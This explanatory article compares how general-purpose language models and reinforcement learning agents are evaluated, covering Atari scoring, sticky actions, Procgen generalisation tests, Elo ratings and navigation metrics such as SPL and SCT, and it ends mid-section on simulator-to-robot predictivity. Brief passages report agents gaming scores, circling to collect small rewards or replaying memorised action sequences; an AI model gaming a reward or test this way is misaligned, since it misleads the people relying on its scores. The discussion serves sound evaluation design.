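# Evaluating general-purpose language models, compared with evaluating reinforcement learning agents in games and navigation

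## What is being tested when a language model or a game-playing agent is evaluated?

Capability evaluation is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what AI systems can and cannot do. An evaluator gives a system tasks, records the outcomes and draws a conclusion about the system's abilities. Developers use these conclusions to compare methods and to judge whether a system is ready for release. Governments have started to rely on them too. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out that several key provisions of the European Union's AI Act refer to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

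Reinforcement learning (RL) agents and general-purpose language models receive similar-looking scores, which support different claims because what is being tested differs. An RL agent learns by trial and error to act in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated house, and researchers usually score it in that same environment. A language model, such as GPT, Gemini or Claude, learns from a very large amount of text, often with images, and people then use that one system to translate, write programs, answer medical questions and do many other tasks.

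### Reinforcement learning agents

At each time step, an RL agent receives the *state*, a description of the environment at that moment, such as the position on a chess board. It selects an *action*, such as a knight move. The environment then passes to a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number. In chess the natural rewards are 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw or for any move before the end. Sometimes the agent receives only part of the state, called an *observation*, such as the camera view down one corridor of a building.

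The agent's *policy* is its rule for selecting actions. A policy can be a simple table with one entry per state, or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. An *episode* is one complete attempt at the task, from the starting state to an end point such as checkmate or a time limit. The rewards of an episode add up to its *return*, in which later rewards usually count for less. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give the standard objective, which is to find the policy π with the highest expected return:

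J(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here R₁ is the reward after the first action, γ (the discount factor) is a number above 0 and no greater than 1, and E is the average over everything that chance affects. If a maze gives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.99, then reaching the exit on the 15th step gives a return of 0.99¹⁴, or about 0.87. Reaching it on the 100th step gives about 0.37, so shorter routes earn higher returns. If γ is 1, both routes earn 1, and the agent gains nothing by finishing sooner.

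An agent is different from the algorithm that produces it. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference with laboratory rats learning a maze. One agent corresponds to one rat. The algorithm, with all its settings fixed, corresponds to the subspecies because it determines how an agent starts out and how the agent's policy changes with experience. A *training run* is one execution of the algorithm from a fresh start. Two runs of the same algorithm produce different agents because the neural networks usually start with different random values and different early actions lead to different later experience.

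Researchers can score a run by how well the agent performs after training or during it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) uses a suite of 26 Atari video games. In one run, an algorithm is trained on each game, and the score is based on the agent's average return over 100 episodes played after training. In their maze example, Patterson and colleagues instead average the return over all of learning, because they want to know how much reward the agent collects while it is still learning.

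### General-purpose language models

The first stage in making a language model is *pretraining*. Software splits a vast collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next. Formally, pretraining maximises the sum of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ) over all positions i in the text, where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use and Θ is the set of parameters. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), modern models are often trained on trillions of tokens.

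Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses, and adjust it towards answers that people prefer. For mathematics and programming, many also add reinforcement learning, with a reward of, for example, +1 when a checking program accepts the answer and −1 when it does not. Since reinforcement learning is used to build language models too, the two traditions of testing are distinguished by what evaluators do after training rather than by the training technique.

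At that point the parameters normally stay fixed. The user writes a *prompt*, text containing a question or an instruction, and the model generates a response. Setting a new task requires only a new prompt. The prompt may contain a few worked examples, from which the model can often pick up the pattern of the task. Van Duijn and colleagues describe this as learning without changing the parameters.

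A language model can also work as an agent when developers wrap it in a *harness*, software that assembles the prompts, stores notes, carries out the model's commands and feeds the results back to it. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a chatbot, which only responds to what a person types, with an agent that operates a web browser or edits program files and receives error messages in return. Such an agent has states, actions and episodes, like any RL agent, but its parameters usually do not change between episodes.

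When a language model is tested with a harness, the score measures the two together. A model that cannot do a task alone may manage it with a notepad and a calculator. Carro and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to report the exact version of the model, the test settings, the tools, and the limit on how much text or how many queries the model may use.

### Testing an algorithm and testing a finished model

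RL research usually tests a learning algorithm. Jordan and colleagues describe the standard protocol as proposing a new algorithm and showing that it outperforms existing ones on benchmark environments. Each algorithm learns from scratch in each environment and is scored there. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) say in *Can we hop in general?* that a researcher who trains agents on Atari games need not care about having an agent that plays Atari well. The games represent some wider class of problems, and the trained policy matters only as evidence about the method that produced it.

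Reinforcement learning agents are customarily tested in the same environment they trained in. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, remark on how far this departs from supervised learning (training on examples with known answers), where researchers keep the training and test data apart. The custom makes sense if the question is how well an algorithm learns, just as measuring how quickly rats learn a maze requires letting them run it. However, the score reveals little about how the resulting policy would perform in other environments.

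By contrast, evaluators of language models mostly take one finished model, leave its parameters unchanged, and give it hundreds of tasks it wasn't separately trained for. They want to know how this particular model behaves, including on requests that appear in no test. The range of such requests has no clear limit, because users can combine tasks at will. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the example of solving an equation through poetry in Latin. The presence of test items in the training data, which researchers call contamination, counts as a defect here.

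Neither custom is universal. In Procgen, a set of games whose levels are generated by a program, the standard procedure is to train a policy on 200 levels and then score it across the full range of levels, most of them new to it. The organisers of the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in a simulated 3D arena, scored agents on tasks they had not encountered. Voelcker and colleagues also mention the engineer who needs a controller for one specific robot and cares about the policy itself. A developer who trains two language models on different data and compares their scores is testing a training method.

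### From performance to capability

Some terms apply to both traditions. An *item* is a single question or task, such as one maze with a marked start and exit. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with a fixed scoring method, such as 100 mazes scored by the share that a system solves. *Performance* is the result a system obtained on particular items under particular conditions, such as solving 80 of those 100 mazes with one minute for each. A *capability* is something the system can do, such as finding its way out of most mazes up to ten squares wide. Evaluators infer capabilities from performance and expect them to hold on new tasks. A *demand* is the amount of a capability that an item requires. For example, a maze with twenty junctions places a higher demand on search than a maze with three.

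Burden defines a system's performance on an item as the expected value of its response, and the usual benchmark score as the average of these values over all items. For a language model, the response can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, while for an RL agent it can be the return. The average depends on the choice of items, so replacing a benchmark's mazes with easier ones raises the score even though the system has not changed. An estimate of capability should not change in this case, and to get one the evaluator must know the demands of each item, preferably as numbers.

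Most interesting tasks require several abilities at once. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris et al., 2023) describes an agent that has to fetch a reward hidden behind one of three walls. The agent must somehow represent that the reward still exists when out of sight, keep track of which wall hides it, and steer over ramps to reach it. A failure alone does not show which of these abilities the agent lacked. An evaluator can narrow down the cause by knowing that the same agent copes with difficult routes and with other memory tasks. The aim is then to build a *capability profile*, an estimate of the system's level on each of several capabilities.

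*ECBD* (2024), a framework for designing language benchmarks, stresses that nobody can observe a capability directly, so a benchmark can only gather evidence for it. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the capability it is said to measure. In a hypothetical example from Burden, a system must tell favourable film reviews from hostile ones, and it passes by identifying the film and looking up its average rating. The test then has poor validity as a measure of understanding reviews. *Reliability* is how consistent the results are when a measurement is repeated. A maze test has low reliability if the same model solves 80 mazes one day and 55 the next. A test can be reliable without being valid, since the system that looks up ratings would get much the same score every time.

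To check a claim about an RL algorithm, researchers must train new agents from scratch, which can take days of computing, whereas they can check a claim about a finished language model by giving it the same prompts again.

### One maze, two tests

Suppose an evaluator draws a maze of five squares by five, with one entrance and one exit.

The RL agent's input is the view straight ahead in a 3D version of the maze. The agent can step forward or turn left or right, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching the exit. It may train for 100,000 steps. The evaluator then scores it over a hundred episodes in the same maze, always starting from the same entrance.

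The language model receives the maze once, as five rows of text, with symbols for open and blocked squares and letters for the entrance and exit. The model is prompted to give a list of moves. A short program then follows the moves across the grid and checks whether they end at the exit without crossing a wall.

If the RL agent succeeds, the algorithm has produced, within that amount of practice, a policy that uses camera images to reach the exit of this maze. The policy may be little more than a fixed sequence of turns. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which describes the simulated arena of the Animal-AI Olympics, notes that training can produce agents that solve particular mazes without any skill that carries over to others. Researchers in animal cognition, by contrast, are usually interested in what an animal does when it first encounters a maze.

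The agent could fail in the maze for reasons that have little to do with finding routes. It may never have reached the exit during training, so it received no reward to learn from. The algorithm's settings may have been poor, or that one training run may have been unlucky. The network may also have failed to distinguish one grey corridor from another. None of these problems would show that the algorithm could not master the maze with more training or better settings.

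A language model that solves the maze, by contrast, has produced a valid route from a complete map on its first attempt and with no practice on that maze, provided that neither the maze nor a near copy was in its training data. It did not have to explore, because the whole layout was in the prompt. It also did not have to interpret images or keep track of squares it had already visited, and it had no opportunity to notice a wrong turn and go back.

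If the model fails, it may be unable to search a map for a route, or it may have lost track of how one row of symbols lines up with the next, or it may have found the right route but written it in a form that the checking program rejects. Van Duijn and colleagues compare such cases to a child who fails a psychological test because she does not understand how the question is worded. They draw on an old distinction in the cognitive sciences between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, its expression on one occasion. In their view, a single success or failure is not enough to show whether the ability is present.

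So the two systems have taken different tests, even though both mazes come from the same drawing. The 3D version requires vision, exploration and memory, and includes a long period of learning, while the text version requires careful reading and planning from a map. If one system succeeds at its version and the other fails, that doesn't show that one is better at mazes.

An evaluator can make the two tests more alike. The RL agent could run with its policy frozen in a maze it has not trained on, and the language model could use a harness that shows it one view at a time and lets it choose one step at a time. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, a 2024 study of physical common sense in language models, takes a step in this direction by placing language models in the Animal-AI arena. Even then, the two systems' training would be very different, because the language model's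 training data includes text about mazes and maps, while the RL agent has only its practice in the simulator.

An evaluator has to decide whether to test an algorithm, a policy, a model alone or a model with its harness, and whether to use familiar tasks or new ones. The evaluator also has to decide whether reaching a maze's exit is enough or a short route should earn more, and whether to compare the result with random wandering or with a person's performance. It is harder to decide what the score means. Burden argues that evaluation is fundamentally a form of prediction, since people test a system to learn how it will behave later. By that standard, a score on one maze is useful to the extent that it helps predict how the system will do on the next.

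## How are reinforcement learning agents scored in games?

The best-known games benchmark for RL agents is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* to test whether a single algorithm could handle many different tasks without being tailored to any of them. They chose commercial games partly because other people had designed them. Researchers who design their own test tasks may unintentionally make them suit their methods.

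At each step the agent receives the screen, an image 160 pixels wide and 210 high. It chooses one of 18 actions: the nine joystick positions, each with or without the button pressed. The reward is usually the change in the game's score since the previous frame, so an episode's undiscounted rewards add up to the final score.

Bellemare and colleagues adjusted the settings of their algorithms on five games, then ran each algorithm with those settings fixed on 50 others, picked at random from a list of suitable titles. A new agent learned each game over 5,000 training episodes, so only the algorithm and its settings had to carry over to new games. The agent's score was its average over 500 further episodes without learning. One method, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games and much worse on the rest. Tuning on all 55 games could have hidden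 that weakness. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues noted in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that some later researchers tuned their algorithms on the whole suite, or even separately for each game.

The game's score is also an imperfect measure of how well an agent plays, because in some games an agent can earn the most points by circling to collect small rewards and ignoring the aim of the game.

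### The human-normalised score

Raw scores from different games do not average sensibly. In the tables of *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), the human player scores 9.6 points in Boxing and 32,667 in Crazy Climber, so an average of the two would say almost nothing about Boxing. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

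The random score is what a program earns by choosing actions at random. Suppose random play earns 200 points in a game, the human reference earns 7,000 and the agent earns 3,600. The agent's normalised score is (3,600 − 200) / (7,000 − 200) = 3,400 / 6,800 = 0.5. Random play always scores 0 and the human reference 1, or 100%, but an agent can score below 0 or above 1. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* uses this formula to present the results of the deep Q-network (DQN), a 2015 agent that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score.

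A score of 0.5 means the agent's points were halfway between those of random play and those of the human. Getting halfway may take much more or much less than half the skill, depending on how the game awards points.

The formula also produces extreme percentages when the human barely beats random play. In the basketball game Double Dunk, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* gives −16.0 points for random play and −14.4 for the human, a gap of 1.6. An improved version of DQN scored −6.4, which is 9.6 points better than random play, or 600%. The original DQN scored −21.6, or −350%. A difference of about 15 points in the game therefore becomes a difference of 950 percentage points.

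One such game can dominate the mean over a whole suite, so researchers have often reported the median, which is the score on the middle game when the games are ranked by score. But an agent's scores in its worst games can fall to zero without changing the median. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a compromise, the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

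### Whose play is the human reference?

Bellemare and colleagues took their human scores from a beginner who had never played Atari 2600 games, and said they were not offering an accurate measure of human ability. For DQN, the human was a professional games tester, who practiced each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each, with the sound off. An agent that scores above 100% on this scale has beaten the tester's score after those two hours of practice.

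Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, objected to calling Atari agents superhuman, noting that AI developers had tested their Go and StarCraft programs against top players. They found registered world records for 58 of the 61 Atari games they studied. On the usual scale, these records had a median of about 4,400%, while Rainbow, a leading agent at the time that combined six improvements to DQN, had a median of 200%. When they replaced the tester's score in the formula with the world record, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games.

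Human records are a better basis for claiming that an agent outplays all people. But they are a harsh standard for ordinary competence, because a record is the best game anyone has registered, while an agent's score is an average over many episodes. Record holders have also often played for several hours straight, whereas researchers commonly stopped agents after five or 30 minutes.

These time limits also distort comparisons between agents. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies and its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed, so a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a five-minute limit. All strong agents then reach the limit with nearly the same score. Toromanoff and colleagues proposed letting episodes run for up to 100 hours and stopping them early only after five minutes without reward.

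Agents have since come much closer to the records. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists four later agents with median scores between about 25% and 51% of the way from random play to the record. The two best had almost the same median, although one had trained on 10 billion frames and the other on 200 million. By then DeepMind's Agent57 had passed the usual human reference on all 57 games of the standard suite, which is easier than beating the records.

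### Memorised moves and sticky actions

The original ALE was fully deterministic. Each game began in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always led to the same result. An agent could therefore earn a high score by finding one good sequence and replaying it, without learning to respond to what was on the screen.

To show how far this could go, Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm called the Brute. It stores the action sequences it has tried and the rewards they earned, and follows the best sequence so far, occasionally inserting a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

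Their solution was *sticky actions*, which means that at every frame there is a 25% chance that the emulator repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's new one. An agent that watches the screen can adjust when a jump comes a moment late, but one that replays a fixed list of actions soon falls out of step with the game. If the list contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all 20 happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

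The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of training.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic version, the Brute scores about twice as high as DQN at Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, its scores fall sharply, while DQN's hardly change.

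Other researchers had tried to solve the problem by starting each episode with a random number of idle frames. The game remains deterministic after that, and Machado and colleagues report that methods like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones breaks up memorised sequences, but it can also ruin good play. In Q\*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid, a single wrong move can send it over the edge. With sticky actions, the agent can cancel a move by choosing to do nothing on the next frame, and this will probably take effect in time.

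Machado and colleagues also recommended making all 18 actions available in every game and ending training episodes only when the game is over. Many researchers had supplied only the actions that work in a particular game, or had ended an episode after the first lost life, which gives the agent a hint that dying is bad. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under the stricter rules, its median score relative to the world records fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. That 1.6-percentage-point drop is almost as large as the 1.8-point gap they found between DQN and Rainbow under equal conditions. A researcher who compared a new agent under the old rules with Rainbow under the new ones could easily mistake the effect of the rules for progress.

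### Separating training levels from test levels

Sticky actions change the timing of moves, but the agent still plays the levels it trained on. An evaluator needs to test it on new levels to find out whether it has learned more than how to play those.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a simple game called CoinRun for this purpose. A character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin at the right without touching an obstacle. A program generates each level from a number called a *seed*, so it can make a practically endless number of them. The researchers trained agents on a fixed set of levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator, with no further learning. They did the same with random mazes from 3 to 25 squares wide, in which the agent saw only the nine-by-nine squares around it.

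| Task | Training levels | Solved among training levels | Solved among new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| CoinRun | 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| CoinRun | 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| Random mazes | 1,000 | 92.1% | 68.1% |
| Random mazes | 16,000 | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| Random mazes | 128,000 | 99.1% | 99.1% |

The difference between the last two columns is the *generalisation gap*. An agent trained on 100 levels of CoinRun looks almost perfect in training but fails a third of the new levels. For mazes, a clear gap remains even with 16,000 training examples.

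The same team extended the method to the 16 games of the Procgen Benchmark in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). The generator varies each level's layout and images, and where and when enemies appear. All the games use the same 15 actions and show the agent a 64-by-64-pixel colour image. In the hard setting, an agent trains on 500 levels of one game for 200 million steps. The easy setting uses 200 levels and 25 million steps. The evaluator then draws test levels from the generator's full range.

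For each Procgen game, the designers chose a minimum and a maximum that roughly bound the possible returns, then rescaled returns so that the minimum becomes 0 and the maximum becomes 1. This scale does not use human scores, so a 0.5 on Procgen is not comparable with a human-normalised 0.5 on Atari.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents with small training sets did much better on those levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, a larger training set eventually improved scores on the training levels too. The researchers attribute this to the easy levels in a varied set, which prepare the agent for harder ones.

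In another experiment, the researchers trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as in most Atari games, where a player who finishes one level moves on to the next. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games. But when the researchers shuffled the order at test time, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general, which the training scores alone had not revealed.

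The choice of benchmark can also change which algorithm looks better. Rainbow was a leading agent on Atari, but on Procgen it was much less consistent than PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. It still did clearly better than PPO in several games. Both algorithms trained on the full range of levels, so the comparison shows how well they learn from varied experience, not how large their generalisation gaps are.

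New levels of a familiar game are only partly new, because the rules, controls and goal stay the same. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that the organisers of a 2020 competition based on Procgen created four more games and held them back for the evaluation. This guards against algorithms that suit only the 16 public games.

### Measuring how fast an agent learns

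Agents are usually trained on Atari games for 200 million frames, which Machado and colleagues put at about 38 days of continuous play. A person can become fairly good at most of these games in an afternoon. A score after that much training is a poor measure of how efficiently an algorithm uses its experience.

Atari 100k limits how much experience the agent gets. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) established the format, with 26 games and about 100,000 actions in each. The emulator repeats every action for four frames, so the agent sees about 400,000 frames, one five-hundredth of the usual allowance. At 60 frames a second, this is a little under two hours of play, about as long as the professional tester practised.

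An algorithm that scores low on Atari 100k may still play well after longer training, because some algorithms improve slowly at first. Machado and colleagues compared DQN with an older type of algorithm that relies on hand-designed descriptions of the screen. In the shooting game Beam Rider, the older method led by 1,149 points to 694 after 10 million frames, but DQN led by 5,701 to 2,232 after 200 million. Because the better algorithm can depend on the length of training, Machado and colleagues recommend reporting scores at several points during training.

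The limit applies only to experience in the real game, not to computing. The agent in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* learns to predict what the game will do next and then practises in the predicted game. It took about 15 million practice steps this way, none of which counted towards the limit of 100,000. The limit makes sense if the aim is to prepare for tasks such as robotics, where real experience is slow and expensive to collect, but it would be misleading as a measure of the total computing used in training.

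The 26 games are also easier to learn quickly than Atari games in general, because the researchers kept only those on which their own method or Rainbow had done better than random play within the 100,000 actions. An average over these games is weak evidence of how well an agent would do on games where it must explore for a long time before it finds any reward.

### Games between opponents

In chess or Go, a result depends on who the opponent was, so researchers use ratings. Under the Elo system, which comes from chess, the predicted chance that player *i* beats player *j* is

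1 / (1 + 10^((θⱼ − θᵢ)/400))

where θᵢ and θⱼ are their ratings. Equal ratings give each player a chance of 50%, and a lead of 200 points gives the stronger player about 76%. A program adjusts the ratings until the predictions fit the recorded wins and losses as well as possible.

Elo gives each player a single number, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If these results never vary, all three players receive the same rating, and Elo predicts an even contest between any two. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless found Elo consistently reliable in practice for ranking agents from limited data. The paper also applied Elo to Atari by counting the agent with the higher score in a game as the winner, which removes the need for a human reference. On this data, a newer method that searches for the ranking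 with the fewest disagreements with the observed results did significantly better than Elo.

### Current practice

Researchers have largely adopted the stricter Atari rules. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for RL experiments, turns sticky actions on by default. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) follows the settings of Machado and colleagues, with all 18 actions and episodes that last until the game is over. It reports human-normalised scores and summarises them with the interquartile mean over several training runs. Computing time still limits what researchers can test. Toromanoff and colleagues needed about a week on one graphics processor to train one agent on one game, and at that rate the whole suite would take more than a year. The experiments in *Deep Double Q-learning* include a set of 11 games, five of which are said to predict an algorithm's median score over all 57 games.

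The easy setting of Procgen has become a common way to test agents on new levels. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it alongside Atari 100k to test different things, and *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes Procgen's protocol as standard. The human reference remains the least settled part of Atari scoring, since the formula based on a professional tester's scores is still in use despite the case for using world records instead.

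In their September 2026 survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues count game playing among the most standardised areas of evaluation in their field. They also distinguish an algorithm that can learn many games from a policy that can play games it wasn't trained on, a difference that a table of game scores can hide. DreamerV3, a recent RL algorithm, handles more than 150 tasks with a single set of training settings, but it trains a separate policy for each. Neither its results nor good scores on Procgen's new levels show that a policy trained on one game could play another.

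## How are navigation agents scored?

A navigation agent steers a real or simulated robot towards a goal using a camera and sometimes other sensors. Researchers often test the agent in buildings it did not train in, so their scores measure generalisation better than most Atari scores do. By 2018, research groups were using so many incompatible versions of the task that a working group drew up common rules. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang et al., 2018) sets out the group's recommendations and distinguishes three types of goal.

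In a PointGoal task, the agent receives the coordinates of its goal, such as a spot 5 metres ahead and 3 metres to the left. These give the direction of the goal but not a route around the walls. In an ObjectGoal task, the agent has to reach any object of a named category, such as a refrigerator. It also has to recognise a refrigerator and search where people usually keep them, so a failure may come from poor vision or poor route-finding. In an AreaGoal task, the agent has to reach a type of room, such as a kitchen. In vision-and-language navigation, it follows a written instruction, such as "leave the room and go straight on until the sink".

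### What counts as reaching the goal

In some early tests, an episode ended in success as soon as the agent came close enough to the goal. An agent could pass by wandering past the goal without recognising it. Anderson and colleagues therefore recommended an action, DONE, that the agent uses to end the episode. The evaluator checks the agent's position at that moment, and an agent that never chooses DONE fails.

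"On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents" recommends measuring distance along the shortest walkable path, or *geodesic distance*. An agent half a metre from the goal in a straight line may have to walk 12 metres to get around a wall. By default, the agent should stop within two body widths of the goal, which is 0.4 metres for a simulated robot 0.2 metres wide. Tests with written instructions typically allow 3 metres, so their success rates are not comparable with those of stricter tests.

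A further rule is needed when the goal is an object, because something like a sofa has no single location. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the agent should stop within about a metre of the object's surface, measured in a straight line, where the object is visible. The visibility condition rules out most stops on the wrong side of a wall.

### How much the agent has already seen

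An agent that knows a building has an easier task than a newcomer. Anderson and colleagues asked researchers to state exactly how much experience of the test building an agent had before the test, and described three regimes:

- With no prior exploration, the agent starts in a building it has never encountered.
- With pre-recorded exploration, the agent receives a recording of a tour that a person or another program made, and can use it to build a map.
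- With time-limited exploration, the agent may look around for itself until it has travelled a set distance, such as 500 metres. Repeating the test with larger allowances shows how much the extra exploration helps.

Some navigation tests still use exploration recorded in advance. In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) tested five navigation models on two robots in five real places. They first steered the robot along each route by hand and stored images along the way. The models then had to follow these images to the place shown in the last one. Success in this test shows that a model can retrace a known route, but the test doesn't measure whether it can find a new one.

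Training in a copy of the test building goes well beyond these regimes. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case from the robot maker Idealworks and the chip company NVIDIA. A policy trained only in other simulated environments reached its goal in 65.3% of runs in a real test hall, averaged over four scenarios. A version trained in a *digital twin*, a detailed simulated copy of the hall, reached 82.9%, and photorealistic versions of the training images raised this to 91.7%. Some of the gain may have come from training images that matched the robot's camera. The 91.7% is weaker evidence of how the robot would perform in unknown buildings than the same score from a robot with no previous exposure to the hall or a copy of it.

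### Success weighted by path length

The success rate treats a direct route and a long detour alike. Anderson and colleagues proposed a main score that separates them, *success weighted by path length* (SPL):

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes. For episode *i*, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. Suppose the shortest path is 10 metres in each of three episodes:

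| Episode | Sᵢ | Path taken | Contribution to SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct success | 1 | 10 m | 10/10 = 1 |
| Success with a detour | 1 | 20 m | 10/20 = 0.5 |
| Failure | 0 | 14 m | 0 |

Suppose an agent takes the shortest path in one episode, takes a path twice as long as the shortest in a second, and fails the third. Its success rate is 2/3, or 0.67, and its SPL (success weighted by path length) is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5. An agent that always succeeds but travels twice the shortest distance also has an SPL of 0.5, and so does one that fails half the time and otherwise takes the shortest path. Reporting the success rate alongside SPL distinguishes these agents.

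In an unknown building, even an agent that searches sensibly will rarely score 1, because the formula compares its path with that of someone who already knows the way. When the goal is a type of object, ℓᵢ is the distance to the nearest example. If the nearest chair is 3 metres away but out of sight, and the agent walks straight to another one 9 metres away, it succeeds but scores only 0.33.

Anderson and colleagues expected an SPL of 0.5 to be a good score in reasonably complex new environments, and suggested measuring people's scores on each dataset for comparison. PointGoal agents soon did much better in simulation. In *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021) cite a training method that had produced success rates above 96% and an SPL above 0.91.

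Success rate and SPL are still the standard measures for finding objects, according to *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026). SPL has also spread to video games. The ARC-AGI-3 games use a score derived from it, and *Mine Odyssey* (2026) applies it to 180 tasks in Minecraft, using a search algorithm to compute the reference paths. These paths can be inexact because the search relies on a simplified model of how a player moves. The software also records the player's position only about once a second, so it can miss part of the path the player took.

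### Faults of SPL and proposed replacements

Batra and colleagues list several faults of SPL but still recommend it because there is no agreed successor. One is that every failure scores 0, whether the agent crosses 30 metres of building and stops a centimetre outside the permitted zone or never moves at all. A variant called SoftSPL, described in *Multimodal Perception for Goal-oriented Navigation* (2025), replaces the yes-or-no success term with a measure of closeness to the goal. This gives credit for near misses but weakens the requirement that the agent arrive.

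The sharp boundary also makes SPL noisy. An agent might follow almost the same route every time, with a path efficiency of 0.9, but stop just inside the zone in half the episodes and just outside in the rest because its wheels slip slightly. Each episode would score either 0.9 or 0. Over 100 episodes, the average would be about 0.45 with a standard error of 0.045, so the scores of two identical agents could easily differ by several hundredths. Researchers therefore need many episodes to detect a small improvement.

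SPL values from different datasets are not comparable if the typical path lengths differ. A one-metre detour reduces the score to 0.67 on a two-metre path but only to 0.95 on a 20-metre path. An agent that makes detours of the same length can therefore score higher on a dataset of large buildings.

Turning on the spot costs nothing either, because it adds no distance. An agent can spin through a full circle at every corner to look around and still receive a perfect score. Yokoyama and colleagues made a broader objection, that the shortest path is often not the fastest. A robot that hugs a corner may have to stop, turn and start again, while one that takes a wider curve keeps moving. They proposed *success weighted by completion time* (SCT), which for one episode is

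SCT = S · T / max(C, T)

where C is the time the agent took and T is the shortest time in which a robot with the same speed limits and way of moving could have reached the goal.

They compared an agent that had to stop before turning with one that could drive in curves, at the same maximum speeds. On a real robot in an apartment, the averages over two routes with three runs each were:

| Agent | Time | Distance | SPL | SCT |
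|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops to turn | 74 s | 6.8 m | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Drives in curves | 48 s | 7.0 m | 0.89 | 0.57 |

SPL puts the slower agent slightly ahead. Twelve runs are few, but the same pattern appeared in simulation over several hundred episodes. SCT's drawback is that T is harder to obtain than a shortest path. Yokoyama and colleagues had to write a planning program that estimates T from a map and the robot's speed limits, and the score depends on how accurate that estimate is.

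Neither SPL nor SCT directly measures collisions. Guerrier and colleagues object that two runs with the same success score can differ greatly in how often the robot hits things. They recorded collisions and the remaining distance to the goal separately. In a simple corridor, two of their five models completed all three runs without a collision. The other three, including newer and more elaborate designs, had collisions and did not reliably recognise the goal.

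### Does a simulator score predict what a robot will do?

Most navigation scores come from simulators, which are faster, cheaper and safer than robots. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) checked whether agents that do better in a simulator also do better in reality. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room in three different ways and scanned each arrangement to make a simulated copy. Nine PointGoal agents then attempted the same five routes in each arrangement, three times in simulation and three times on a small wheeled robot, for a total of 810 runs.

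The researchers plotted each agent's simulated score against its real one and calculated the correlation. A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and one near 0 means the simulated score barely helps predict the real one. They began with settings close to those of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a competition held entirely in simulation.

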